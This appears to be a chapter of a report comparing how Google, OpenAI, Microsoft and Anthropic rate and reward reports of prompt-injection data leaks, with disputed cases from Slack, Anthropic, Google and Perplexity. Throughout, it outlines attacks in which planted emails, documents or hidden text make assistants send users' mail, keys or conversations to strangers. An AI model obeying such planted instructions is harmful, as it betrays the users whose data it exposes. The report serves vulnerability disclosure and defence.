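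In April 2025, Google held its first live hacking event devoted to AI, in Tokyo. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* lists more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards from the event. That is about eight times what Google paid in the whole first year. The average was also higher, at around $5,700 per report, but this may mostly reflect who took part, since the event was by invitation only.

Google said it had paid more than $430,000 in total for AI flaws by October 2025. This is hard to reconcile with the other two figures, which add up to at least $450,000. Google may have paid some of the Tokyo rewards later or counted them differently. Either way, most of the money in the first two years went to rewards from one event.

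Payments then rose quickly. Google paid about $890,000 for AI flaws in 2025, including $390,000 through the new program in its first three months, according to heise online. (TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* gives $350,000 for the new program.) Clearer rules and higher rewards may have helped, but some of the program's early payments could have come from another live event, which Google held in Mexico City that October to cover AI, Android and its cloud service. Google initially paid $458,000 at the event, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $458,000 at Live Hacking Event*, and the total had reached $566,000 by the time of its annual review.

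AI accounted for about 5% of the $17.1 million that Google paid researchers in 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* reports that Google paid over $3.7 million for the Chrome browser and over $3.5 million for cloud services. The published totals for AI combine leaks with all the other categories, so we can't tell from them whether Google has paid more for leaks or for rogue actions.

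### Leaks beside ordinary software flaws

Google can pay much more for an ordinary flaw that exposes private data than for a leak through an AI assistant. Under its general rules of early 2025, it paid up to $50,000 for a flaw that let an attacker get past the controls on its servers and read highly sensitive personal information, and up to $31,337 for one that exposed other personal or confidential information. The maximum for an AI leak is $15,000, less than half of either amount, although the theft of a medical letter would harm the victim just as much.

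The difference makes sense if Google is also paying for reliability and reach. An attacker with a server flaw may be able to request one user's data after another and succeed every time, without the users doing anything. An attacker who plants an email has to reach each victim, wait for the victim to ask a question that retrieves the email, and hope that the model follows the instructions in it.

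Cross-site scripting is a closer comparison. In this attack, an outsider gets their own code to run in the victim's browser as if it came from a website the victim trusts. Under the general rules, Google pays at most $20,000, $15,000 and $10,000 for this flaw in its three main groups of sites, the same amounts as for rogue actions in the three tiers of AI products. This could be a coincidence, but it would be reasonable to price the two alike, because in both cases an outsider uses the authority of someone who has already signed in, as in Hardy's story of the confused deputy.

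Google's largest rewards are for gaining control of whole systems. In November 2026, *Google Cloud raises top bug bounty to USD $250,000* (Sugue, 2026) described a new reward for anyone who can show full administrative control over arbitrary customers' projects in Google Cloud. The attack can't rely on stolen passwords, existing access or any action by a user. The reward is nearly 17 times the maximum for an AI leak, but a successful attacker could control the data and software of any company that uses the service. Google (2025) listed maximums of $250,000 for Chrome and $300,000 for its most important mobile apps.

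### What the prices reveal

Harm is only one of the things that affect the reward Google pays for a report. The difference in rewards therefore doesn't mean that Google considers a leak three-quarters as bad as a rogue action, or control of its cloud 17 times worse.

Model theft is the clearest example. The complete parameters of a leading Gemini model must be among Google's most valuable secrets, but the program offers at most $5,000 for showing how to take them, a third of the maximum for showing how to leak one person's private data. Google surely considers losing the model at least as serious, but it probably expects few outsiders to find a way to extract a whole model and knows that $5,000 wouldn't persuade a thief who had found one to report it.

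Google also adjusts its rewards to the number and quality of the reports it receives, even when the harm from a flaw has not changed. It cut its rewards for Chrome flaws in May 2026, and SecurityWeek reported that Google was also ending some bonuses after a surge in submissions produced with AI. In October, Google quadrupled the base reward for one common class of Chrome flaw to $2,000, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs*.

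The same flood of reports led Google to temporarily stop accepting product vulnerabilities through its open-source program (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Sugue reports that automated tools had also sent more submissions to the cloud program, while the number of valid ones stayed stable for 18 months. None of these accounts mentions a change to the AI program's rewards. If automated tools become good at finding leaks in Gemini, however, rewards for reporting leaks could fall just when criminals can find them more easily.

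Comparisons within the AI table are more reliable than comparisons between programs, because Google set those rewards together and one panel applies them. They are good evidence that Google wants researchers to look for leaks before phishing pages or false memories, and that it regards a leak of sensitive data as a security problem even when the attacker's only tool was an email. But the table is weaker evidence of how Google would choose between protecting users' privacy and preventing rogue actions, because the rewards for the two differ by $5,000 in one tier and apparently not at all in the other two.

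## How OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic classify data leaks

Google treats it as a security flaw if an email can make Gemini send out a user's mail. OpenAI would handle the same leak from ChatGPT in a program for safety problems, where the highest reward is half of Google's base maximum. Microsoft would rate the leak mainly by whether the victim had to click on anything. Anthropic's rules don't mention such leaks by name, but the company has accepted reports of closely related flaws.

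### OpenAI's two programs

In 2023, OpenAI began paying outsiders to report flaws, but it excluded problems with how its models behave. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes the company's explanation that safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Researchers could report such problems through a feedback form, but OpenAI did not pay for these reports.

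That policy was reasonable for a chatbot that said something rude, but less so once ChatGPT could read a user's mail, because a misled model could then do real damage. On 25 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a second program, the Safety Bug Bounty, for AI-specific risks that may not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. The first risk it lists is an attack in which text from someone else hijacks a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information.

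The older Security Bug Bounty still covers ordinary software flaws. OpenAI tells researchers to use it for anything that lets a user reach features or data beyond their authorised permissions. (Quinn, in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, lists this kind of access under the safety program, but OpenAI's own announcement sends it to security.)

The division follows from the confused deputy problem. A hijacked agent reads the mailbox with the victim's permission, so no permission check has failed, whereas a check has failed if a stranger can open the mailbox directly. Some leaks involve both problems. In Check Point's second finding, the assistant was misled and a shared service was faulty. Staff from both OpenAI programs assess incoming reports and can move them between the programs.

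Moving a report between OpenAI's safety and security bug bounty programs could change the reward considerably. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the safety program pays up to $7,500 for a severe, consistently reproducible problem if the report also recommends clear steps for dealing with it. The program covers connectors, including those built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking assistants to other services. The security program pays up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in November in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. The bonuses in that headline go to well-written reports and returning researchers.

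OpenAI has a reasonable case for sending reports of hijacked agents to its safety staff, who presumably know more about why models obey planted text. Paying less for these reports is harder to justify, because the same emails are exposed whether an attacker hijacks an agent or exploits a server flaw. OpenAI may expect attacks that use planted emails to be easier to find than server flaws, or less reliable for an attacker. Google also pays less for AI leaks than for server flaws that expose private data, but the gap is wider at OpenAI.

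Most researchers earn far less than these maximums. In the safety program's first days, Quinn reported that it had paid an average of $500 for two reports. The security program's average over the previous three months was about $591. OpenAI has since raised the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical security flaws more than fourfold on average, so the typical security payment has probably risen. Pogorelec mentions no increase for the safety program.

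OpenAI also accepts reports of other potentially harmful actions by its agents if the researcher shows "plausible and material harm". The wording doesn't require an attacker, so it might cover an assistant that put a client's medical history into a note to the whole team, which Google's categories don't. The email telling a dentist's receptionist about a divorce would be less likely to qualify, because the researcher would have to show that the disclosure did material harm.

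### Testing the 50% rule

OpenAI requires a hijacked agent's behaviour to be reproducible at least 50% of the time. A planted email that works one time in ten does not meet that threshold, however much harm it could do if an attacker sent it widely. OpenAI might still fix the flaw, but the researcher could not count on a reward.

The rule makes reports easier to check. If an attack works half the time, five attempts give a 97% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.5⁵). If it works one time in ten, OpenAI's staff need 29 attempts for a 95% chance. The rule also keeps OpenAI from paying for an attack that worked once by luck. An attack that works 10% of the time has about a 1 in 600 chance of working five or more times out of ten.

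However, a valid report of an attack close to the threshold could easily fail a short test by chance. An attack that works exactly half the time has a 38% chance of succeeding fewer than five times in ten attempts. OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement how many attempts its staff make.

Twenty-nine attempts is also not many for a company that can automate the test. The difficulty of checking is a better reason for a threshold of perhaps 10%, or for a smaller reward for less reliable attacks, than for a threshold of 50%. A stronger argument for the 50% threshold is that it discourages weak reports. Other companies are receiving more and more of these from people using AI tools.

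The rule may become less suitable as models improve. In OpenAI's October tests, indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Sol less than 3% of the time. Because that figure is an average, a few attacks may work much more often, so researchers can still find some that qualify. But if training blocks the most reliable attacks first, more of the remaining leaks will fall below the threshold, including some that are still dangerous.

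### Leaks that get no CVE number

The companies also have different rules for publicly recording flaws. OpenAI and Microsoft can each issue CVE numbers for their own products. OpenAI (2025) says in its November policy that it will generally assign numbers to flaws in software it distributes and generally not to flaws on its servers. The policy also excludes model safety problems such as jailbreaks and hallucinations.

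ChatGPT's Deep Research feature and code containers run on OpenAI's servers, so under this policy, leaks like ShadowLeak and the two that Check Point found would normally get no number, even though an outsider could have used them to take private data. Microsoft gave numbers to all three ReLeak flaws, which it also fixed on its own servers.

A count of CVE entries will therefore show more leaks in Copilot than in ChatGPT, whatever the true numbers are. Microsoft's list is longer partly because the company is more open about leaks.

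### Microsoft's severity classification

Microsoft publishes a severity classification for flaws in AI systems, which its staff use as a guide when they assess reports. The first version, described in Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, had three main categories:

- Inference manipulation changes a model's response to a particular request without changing the model itself. Planted instructions belong here.
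- Model manipulation changes the model during training, for example by tampering with its training data.
- Inferential information disclosure lets an attacker work out private information from the model's responses.

Microsoft has since dropped model manipulation. It removed the category from its Copilot rewards in September 2025 to match the classification.

Microsoft has also changed how it treats planted instructions. In 2023 it called them "command injection" and counted them as a vulnerability if they substantially changed the model's behaviour, for instance by making it do a completely different task. Its current classification uses the usual name, prompt injection, and requires a specific effect on security. The older name probably explains why the CVE entry for EchoLeak describes the flaw as "Ai command injection".

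The rating then depends on what the injection achieves and what the victim has to do. Microsoft rates an injection Critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data with no action by the victim, and Important if the victim has to do something, such as click one or more times. An injection that only influences what the model writes ranks below both.

Microsoft would have rated the early version of EchoLeak, which needed a click, as Important. It rated the later version, which used an image, as Critical, although the attacker could take the same data in both.

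Microsoft gives privileged actions on another user's behalf the same severity ratings as data theft. An email that makes Copilot delete a user's files could be rated Critical, and so could one that makes it send them to a stranger. For its flagship products, Google pays more for reports of such actions than for reports of data theft. Microsoft's approach seems better suited to assistants, because leaks and actions often overlap in them.

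As Microsoft words the rule, the sensitivity of the data doesn't affect the rating of a prompt injection, so a stolen lunch invitation could get the same rating as a stolen diagnosis. Sensitivity does affect the rating of inferential disclosure. If an attacker gets a model to reveal what another user typed, Microsoft rates the flaw Important when the text is confidential and Low when it is general or public. That kind of leak can't be rated Critical, even if the victim did nothing to cause it. One possible reason is that it exposes what someone typed into the model, while a prompt injection may expose a whole mailbox.

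Microsoft doesn't always follow the table. SearchLeak needed a click, so it should have been rated Important, but Microsoft's public entry rates it Critical. The classification is only a guide, and staff also consider how easy a flaw is to exploit. Critical seems fairer, since the click gave victims so little protection.

### What Microsoft pays

Microsoft's permanent *Copilot Bounty Program* covers the consumer version of Copilot on the website, in the mobile apps, and in Windows, Edge, WhatsApp and Telegram. Rewards run from $250 to $30,000, and Microsoft can choose to pay more. These are the listed amounts for high-quality reports of the flaws most relevant to leaks.

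| Type of flaw in consumer Copilot | Critical | Important | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference manipulation | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| Information disclosure | $12,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| SQL and command injection | $20,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 |
| Code injection | $30,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |

For inference manipulation, the reward for a leak falls from $8,000 to $4,000 if the leak requires one click. Report quality affects the reward even more, since a poor report of a Critical leak in this category earns $2,000, a quarter of what a good one earns.

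A leak like EchoLeak could fit more than one row. The attack used planted instructions, which makes it inference manipulation, but its CVE entry also uses the terms "information disclosure" and "command injection". In consumer Copilot, a flaw with those three labels could earn $8,000, $12,000 or $20,000. Microsoft pays the highest reward for which a report qualifies, so a researcher has good reason to argue for command injection, the $20,000 label. But that row also covers SQL injection, so Microsoft probably meant it for the older kind of flaw, and a leak through a planted email is more likely to earn $12,000.

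Microsoft's reward program for the work version, Microsoft 365 Copilot, was narrower. It ran from 17 February to 18 March 2026 and was open only to researchers taking part in the company's Zero Day Quest hacking event. It paid nothing for flaws rated Moderate and at most $8,000 for information disclosure, $4,000 less than the consumer program. This is surprising because most of the serious Copilot leaks described earlier were in the work version.

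The event had ended by the time Cato reported the ReLeak flaws in July and August. Cato may still have received a reward, because Microsoft's standard award policy can pay for reports outside a particular program. But while researchers can look up the award for a leak in the consumer version in a dedicated table, the work version now has no such table.

Microsoft also handles unreliable attacks differently from OpenAI. A flaw in consumer Copilot must be reproducible on the latest version, but Microsoft sets no minimum success rate. It asks for the ID of the conversation in which the flaw appeared. If staff can use the ID to look up what Copilot did, they have some evidence even when their own first attempts to reproduce the flaw fail.

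### What Microsoft won't pay for

Both Copilot programs exclude prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone except the attacker. For example, someone who pastes a hostile instruction into their own Copilot and gets back their own mail has not exposed anyone else's data. A researcher can avoid this exclusion by showing that one test account can obtain another's data.

In 2023, Microsoft encouraged people to use a product's feedback channels to report effects limited to the attacker, as they would for other bugs that don't affect security. Google makes almost the same distinction for Gemini.

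Other exclusions could affect real leaks:

- Microsoft excludes flaws that require "extensive or unlikely user actions". Asking Copilot about recent mail should pass this test easily, but asking about one obscure shared document might not.
- It excludes flaws that depend on how a user has configured a product. This would probably cover oversharing.
- It may refuse a type of flaw for which it is already investigating a broad mitigation. Read generously, this could cover a great many planted instructions, since Microsoft is working on general defences such as FIDES.

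The consumer program also tells researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI. This makes sense when only the model is at fault, but responsibility for a leak is less clear. Copilot's model may follow instructions in a planted email because of how OpenAI trained it, while the data gets out because of how Microsoft built the product around it. Microsoft is clearly responsible for fixing the product, and a report that focuses on that part of the leak is more likely to reach the right people.

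Microsoft handles objectionable content separately, without severity ratings. Its list of content problems has eleven categories, including hate speech, election misinformation and unfair treatment of particular groups, but none is about privacy. If an assistant reveals too much through poor judgement, with no attacker involved, the leak therefore fits neither the prompt injection ratings nor the content list, although Microsoft says the list is not exhaustive.

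### Anthropic's line between code and content

Anthropic runs a public bug bounty for flaws in its "infrastructure and code". The policy, dated 7 May 2026, excludes issues with what a model writes, including jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and gives an email address for reporting them. It doesn't mention prompt injection or connectors.

If a planted email makes Claude forward a user's mail through a connector, a researcher could describe the leak as a code flaw, because the software around the model carried out the transfer without checking it. Anthropic could instead see it as a faulty model response and decline the report.

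Anthropic's decisions suggest that its security program does accept such reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection* says the company accepted reports of flaws in its own Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes connectors and confirmed them as high severity (CVSS 8.9). In another case, eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Turn Claude AI Into Data Thief With New Attack* says Anthropic first dismissed a data leak as a model safety issue, then accepted it as a valid security issue.

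Anthropic's current policy leaves more room for these reports than its earlier disclosure policy, which it closed in May (Anthropic, 2026). The earlier policy excluded "adversarial testing of our models" as well as content problems, and almost any test with a planted email is adversarial testing of a model. The new policy drops that phrase, which should make a leak harder to dismiss, but it would be clearer if Anthropic stated that leaks through connectors are in scope.

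Several of Anthropic's other rules matter for leaks:

- Researchers must supply a working proof of concept and enough detail to reproduce the flaw. Anthropic sets no minimum success rate.
- Several vulnerabilities with one underlying cause earn one reward. If Anthropic decided that the cause of every such leak was the model's inability to separate instructions from data, it could treat very different leaks as one. Treating each route out as a separate cause would be fairer.
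- If a report leads Anthropic only to describe a risk in its documentation, the reward is $100, at the company's discretion. In the Microsoft 365 Copilot program, a flaw that Microsoft dealt with only in its documentation typically earned nothing.
- For a month after release, Anthropic treats features in beta or research preview as less central to the program. OpenAI does nearly the opposite, by planning campaigns with extra money for researchers who test newly launched features. OpenAI's approach seems better for connectors, since people may link their real mailboxes to a new feature on its first day.

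Anthropic also warns that it may close reports about ways around Claude Code's permission prompts as duplicates while it works on a more general fix. Like Microsoft's exclusion for broad mitigations, this policy avoids paying repeatedly for a known problem. It also gives researchers less reason to look for new examples in the months before the problem is fixed.

Separately, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a jailbreak that broadly defeats its safeguards against biological threats. OpenAI (2026) pays up to $50,000 in a similar private program, nearly seven times what it offers for a hijacked agent that leaks someone's mail. This difference is weak evidence of how either company values privacy, because a biological attack could kill a great many people.

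### One leak under four sets of rules

The table compares how each company would handle a report that an email from a stranger can make its assistant send out a user's private mail. The amounts are the highest listed for that kind of leak. Google's amount comes from the program described in the previous section.

| Company and program | Category for the leak | Required proof | Top reward | What ranks above it | What the program excludes |
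|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, AI program | Sensitive data exfiltration | An attack that leaks sensitive data without the user's approval | $15,000, or $22,500 with the full bonus | Rogue actions in flagship products, at $20,000 before bonuses | Jailbreaks and other content problems |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Third-party prompt injection and data exfiltration | The attack works at least 50% of the time | $7,500 | Critical security flaws, at $30,000 or more, and biological-safety jailbreaks, at $50,000, in other programs | Jailbreaks, and policy bypasses with no demonstrable impact |
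| Microsoft, consumer Copilot | Inference manipulation, or possibly information disclosure | Reproducible on the latest version, with an impact on another user | $8,000, or $12,000 as information disclosure | Code injection, at $30,000 | Injections that affect only the attacker, and content problems |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, February to March 2026 | The same as for consumer Copilot | The same, and rated Critical or Important | $8,000 | Code injection, at $30,000 | The same, and insecure agents that users have built |
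| Anthropic, bug bounty | Not named, but probably a flaw in infrastructure or code | A working proof of concept | The policy text gives no maximum | Unclear for this program | Model content and responses, including jailbreaks |

All four companies exclude ordinary jailbreaks from the programs that cover leaks, but they have accepted, or say they will accept, reports of at least some attacks in which planted text harms someone other than the attacker. They also expect researchers to demonstrate the harm, so leaks that someone can trigger on demand are more likely to qualify than occasional leaks that happen because an assistant misjudges what to share.

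Google, Microsoft and OpenAI use different criteria to judge how serious a leak is. Google pays less when the data is less sensitive. Microsoft rates prompt injection by whether the victim has to click, and OpenAI sets a minimum for how often the attack must work. Microsoft could therefore rate an attack Critical if it needs no click but works one time in ten, while OpenAI would exclude it. An attack that works every time but needs one click would meet OpenAI's minimum, but Microsoft would normally rate it only Important and halve the reward.

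## Reports that companies declined or disputed

Even with published rules, a company's staff must decide whether a particular report describes a flaw. In 2024 and 2025, Slack, Anthropic, Google and Perplexity each rejected a report about an assistant that followed a stranger's instructions, though three of them later changed their positions.

We know about these disputes because the researchers published them. Researchers whose reports were rightly rejected have less reason to publish, so these cases don't show how often companies get such decisions wrong. They are still useful for testing the companies' reasons.

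### "Intended behavior" at Slack

Slack AI answers questions by searching a workplace's messages. On 14 August 2024 the security company PromptArmor told Slack that an employee could use the assistant to steal data from private channels they couldn't open. The attacker left instructions in a public channel. When a colleague asked Slack AI for an access key stored in a private channel, the assistant also retrieved the public message, and its answer included a link containing the key. If the colleague clicked the link, the key went to the attacker.

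According to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*, Slack acknowledged the report the day after receiving it and said on 19 August that there was insufficient evidence of a vulnerability. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* quotes Slack's explanation that every member of a workspace can search its public channels, including channels they haven't joined, and that "This is intended behavior."

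That was true, but PromptArmor had complained that a private key could leave the company, not that people could read a public message. Willison (2024) concluded that Slack did not yet understand the nature or severity of the problem. PromptArmor was more forgiving. It praised Slack's security team for replying quickly and noted that the whole industry still misunderstood prompt injection.

PromptArmor published its account on 20 August. Slack (2024) says it deployed a patch the same day. It describes the attack as possible only "under very limited and specific circumstances" and reports no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. Slack didn't explain what it had changed, or why it deployed a patch one day after saying the report lacked evidence.

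Slack's reason, that everyone involved already had permission, is a good answer to some complaints. If Slack AI finds an old public message that an employee would never have come across, it stays within the permissions, as Copilot does when it finds a forgotten salary spreadsheet. But the reason doesn't justify sending data to a stranger or, in this case, to a colleague with no right to see it. The victim was allowed to read the key and the attacker was allowed to post publicly, but neither permission allowed anyone to send the key to the attacker.

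### A risk that Anthropic had already documented

On 25 October 2025 Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, reported to Anthropic that a document with planted instructions could make Claude send a user's saved conversations to an attacker. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, saying it concerned model safety. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* at the time excluded "content issues with model prompts and responses", and someone reading the report quickly could have classified it that way.

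Rehberger objected in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*: "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." The distinction is right about this case, because an attacker obtained someone else's data, but it is a little too neat in general, since ordinary security work also prevents many accidents. Microsoft (2025) had already described the theft of user data as one of the most widely demonstrated effects of indirect prompt injection.

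Anthropic reversed its decision on 30 October. It told Rehberger that such flaws were in scope and that it had closed his report because of a process error. SecurityWeek reports that this message came after Rehberger had published his findings.

The reversal settled how to classify the problem, but not what Anthropic would do about it. Anthropic's documentation already warned that Claude could be tricked into sending information to outsiders, and advised users to watch Claude while it worked and stop it if it did anything unexpected. In January 2026, PromptArmor wrote that the weakness also affected Cowork, a newer Anthropic product, and that Anthropic had acknowledged but not yet fixed it. PromptArmor also repeated Willison's objection that it isn't fair to ask people who don't program to watch for signs of prompt injection.

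A published warning helps specialists decide whether to give an assistant network access, but it helps much less when the leak works under the default setting, as this one did, because many users will assume the default is safe. Someone who asks for a summary of a document is also unlikely to read the code Claude runs while producing it.

Any assistant that reads documents and can reach a network might be misled, so Anthropic could also argue that the risk comes with the feature. But a company can call a leak inherent in a feature only if it can't prevent the leak without removing the feature. Rehberger proposed a limit on where Claude's code tool could send data, which would have blocked this leak and left the tool working.

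### When the user is the one being tricked

Google gave a different reason in 2025, when Viktor Markopoulos of the security company FireTail reported that Gemini would follow instructions in an email that were invisible to a human reader. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* reports that Google considered this social engineering (manipulating a person) and left the responsibility with the user. According to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*, FireTail was told that the attack "can only result in social engineering".

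Markopoulos had shown Gemini recommending a malicious website as a good place to buy a discounted phone. Android Authority warned that hidden text could also tell Gemini to search the inbox for sensitive information or send out contact details, but it doesn't describe a test in which this happened. Google's response to the attack Markopoulos demonstrated fits its usual rules. Gemini gave a bad answer, but no data left the account, and the user would still have had to visit the site and be deceived by it.

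Google's use of the word "only" is harder to defend. Earlier that year, Nassi and colleagues had used planted text to make Gemini pass a user's emails to an outsider, and Google had responded with new defences. FireTail had shown that Gemini would accept an instruction, but not that the instruction could make it send data to an outsider. That missing evidence didn't entitle Google to rule out theft.

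FireTail's chief executive, Jeremy Snider, replied that reducing social engineering does make users safer, according to Infopackets' *Google Dismisses 'ASCII Smuggling' Attack in Gemini*. Snider's argument seems stronger. Users can't see the hidden text, so it makes less sense to hold them responsible for missing it than for missing a trick they had some chance of spotting. They are also likely to trust a summary from their own assistant more than an email from a stranger. In FireTail's tests, ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude blocked the hidden text, while Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok did not, so the weakness was avoidable even in an assistant that reads email.

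### Perplexity and the missing "security impact"

Comet is a browser with a built-in assistant, made by the AI search company Perplexity. The security company LayerX found that if a user clicked a malicious link, the assistant could take data from the user's connected email and calendar and send it to an outsider. The later one-click attacks on Copilot worked similarly. PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* says that LayerX reported the problem to Perplexity on 27 August 2025 and that Perplexity marked the report "not applicable" the next day.

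LayerX and Perplexity give different accounts of how Perplexity handled a flaw that LayerX reported. *Why AI Browsers Like Perplexity's Comet Could Make the Web Riskier* (Perrigo, 2025) quotes LayerX as saying that Perplexity "could not identify any security impact". Perplexity told Perrigo that the report was poorly worded, that LayerX hadn't answered requests for clarification, and that Perplexity staff later found the flaw independently and patched it. It also said that nobody had exploited the flaw.

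Outsiders can't check either account, but a misunderstanding seems more likely than a decision by Perplexity that stolen email was harmless. Before Comet's launch, the security company Trail of Bits tested it for Perplexity and showed that a hostile web page could get the assistant to collect a user's Gmail messages and send them to an attacker. Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, says in Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) that the work helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Perplexity also fixed a flaw that Brave, the maker of a rival browser, reported in August 2025.

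Perplexity disputed a claim by another security company, SquareX, that Comet could give an attacker control of a user's device. Perplexity called the report "entirely false", according to TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"*. It said that a person, not the assistant, had to carry out the steps, with the browser's developer mode switched on. According to SecurityWeek, Perplexity also said that users must agree to install the local tools involved and confirm the commands. Perplexity said it could not open SquareX's bug report and received no reply when it asked for access.

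The argument that the victim must act is much stronger here than in the LayerX case. Someone who has to change a developer setting, install a tool and approve a command has several chances to stop, whereas someone who clicks a link has one at most. But SquareX was also worried about an attacker breaking into Perplexity's own website, in which case individual users' caution might not help much. The amount of user action required is a good reason to score a flaw lower, but rarely a good reason to say there is no flaw. Microsoft, for example, gave the CoSnitch leak a CVE number even though it began with a click.

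### What 264 companies say they will accept

These four companies all gave people somewhere to send a report. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), which examined the policies of 264 vendors, found that many AI companies had no such channel. The researchers, from the University of Edinburgh, took the companies from nine AI-related product categories kept by the market research company Gartner. They looked for each company's rules on its website, on the main bug bounty platforms and in the standard file that websites use to publish security contacts.

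Ninety-six of the companies (36%) had no apparent way to report a flaw. About 40% offered rewards, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the remaining 8% gave little more than a contact address. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws, though about half of the companies that provide models did.

For those 48, Piao and colleagues sorted each policy's statements by type of problem and by whether the company would accept a report of it. The table gives their counts for the types closest to the disputes above.

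| Type of problem named in the policy | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | 9 | 0 |
| Information disclosure | 7 | 2 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Data leakage | 4 | 2 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, so the difference between 7 to 2 and 10 to 4 means little, but the difference between the top and bottom of the table is much clearer. Companies readily accept a problem they describe as access to someone's data, but often decline one they describe as something the model wrote.

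A leak through a planted email could be described as a data leak or as a model safety issue, and the choice probably matters to whoever reports it. Rehberger considered his finding a data leak, but Anthropic treated it as a model safety issue for five days. A researcher with a similar finding would do well to state whose data left and who received it before explaining how the model was misled.

Piao and colleagues also recorded why companies exclude AI problems. Eight companies mentioned a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said that the model was behaving as expected, five mentioned problems that can't be reproduced consistently, and two said that a patch wasn't possible. Four accepted a low risk. GitHub, for example, accepts some low risks as a trade-off between security and usability. Most of these reasons are sensible when a chatbot invents a fact. When an assistant leaks private information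 to a stranger, it is still reasonable to ask for a demonstrated impact, because a researcher can show one with two test accounts. But it isn't reasonable to dismiss the leak as expected behaviour, because the user didn't agree to share the mailbox, even if everyone expects a model to be misled now and then.

Piao and colleagues offer two explanations for the pattern. One is that companies think their existing rules already cover AI. On this view, a company should fix a leak of sensitive data whether it came from SQL injection or prompt injection, and it needs no special policy for AI. Companies are most willing to accept AI flaws described in terms of ordinary security goals, which supports this explanation. So does the case of Cursor, a coding assistant company that had patched a serious flaw caused by prompt injection even though its policy didn't mention AI flaws.

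The other explanation is that AI flaws differ from ordinary software flaws because engineers can't patch a model as they would patch a program. The paper takes its title from Google's rules on abuse risks and quotes OpenAI's similar reason for excluding model problems from its bug bounty. Piao and colleagues conclude that, by the companies' own account, they are shipping products they may never be able to fix directly.

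Both explanations can be true of the same leak. Slack was able to patch its assistant within a day of refusing the report, presumably without training the model to distinguish instructions from data.

Many of the companies with no reporting channel are young, and Piao and colleagues suspect that they put growth ahead of security processes. Others build on someone else's model, so a researcher may not know which company to tell.

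The study measures what companies wrote, not how they treated the reports they received. It could not include private programs, and it covers changes only up to August 2025. Piao and colleagues listed OpenAI among the companies that accept reports of AI problems only through a separate, unpaid channel. That stopped being true when OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026.

### Too many reports to judge

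Companies also need people to read the reports they receive, and this became much harder in 2026. On 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its Open Source Software Vulnerability Reward Program, which covers Google's free software, such as the Go programming language. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google blamed a sharp increase in automated reports, most of them invalid. These false reports had overwhelmed Google's engineers and the outside maintainers who help review them.

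This is a different program from the one that pays for leaks through Gemini. Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, explains that flaws in open-source projects closely linked to Google's AI products go to the separate AI program, which Google did not pause. The open-source program is still partly open and takes reports about its software supply chain, meaning ways someone could tamper with the code before it reaches users. Google will also handle reports submitted before October, and has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

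The four disputes all came before the flood, so it doesn't explain them. But a similar flood would be especially hard on a program for AI leaks, because a false report can take longer to check than a true one. Suppose a researcher claims that a planted email works one time in ten. If the claim is true, Google's staff will see the leak after ten attempts on average. If someone's AI tool invented the claim, the staff will need about 29 attempts before they can dismiss it.

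Staff under that pressure will be tempted to judge a report by its first few lines, and a real leak caused by planted text can look a lot like the jailbreaks and odd answers they rightly reject. A company can help protect both staff and researchers by asking for evidence that is quick to check, such as the conversation ID that Microsoft requests for Copilot flaws.
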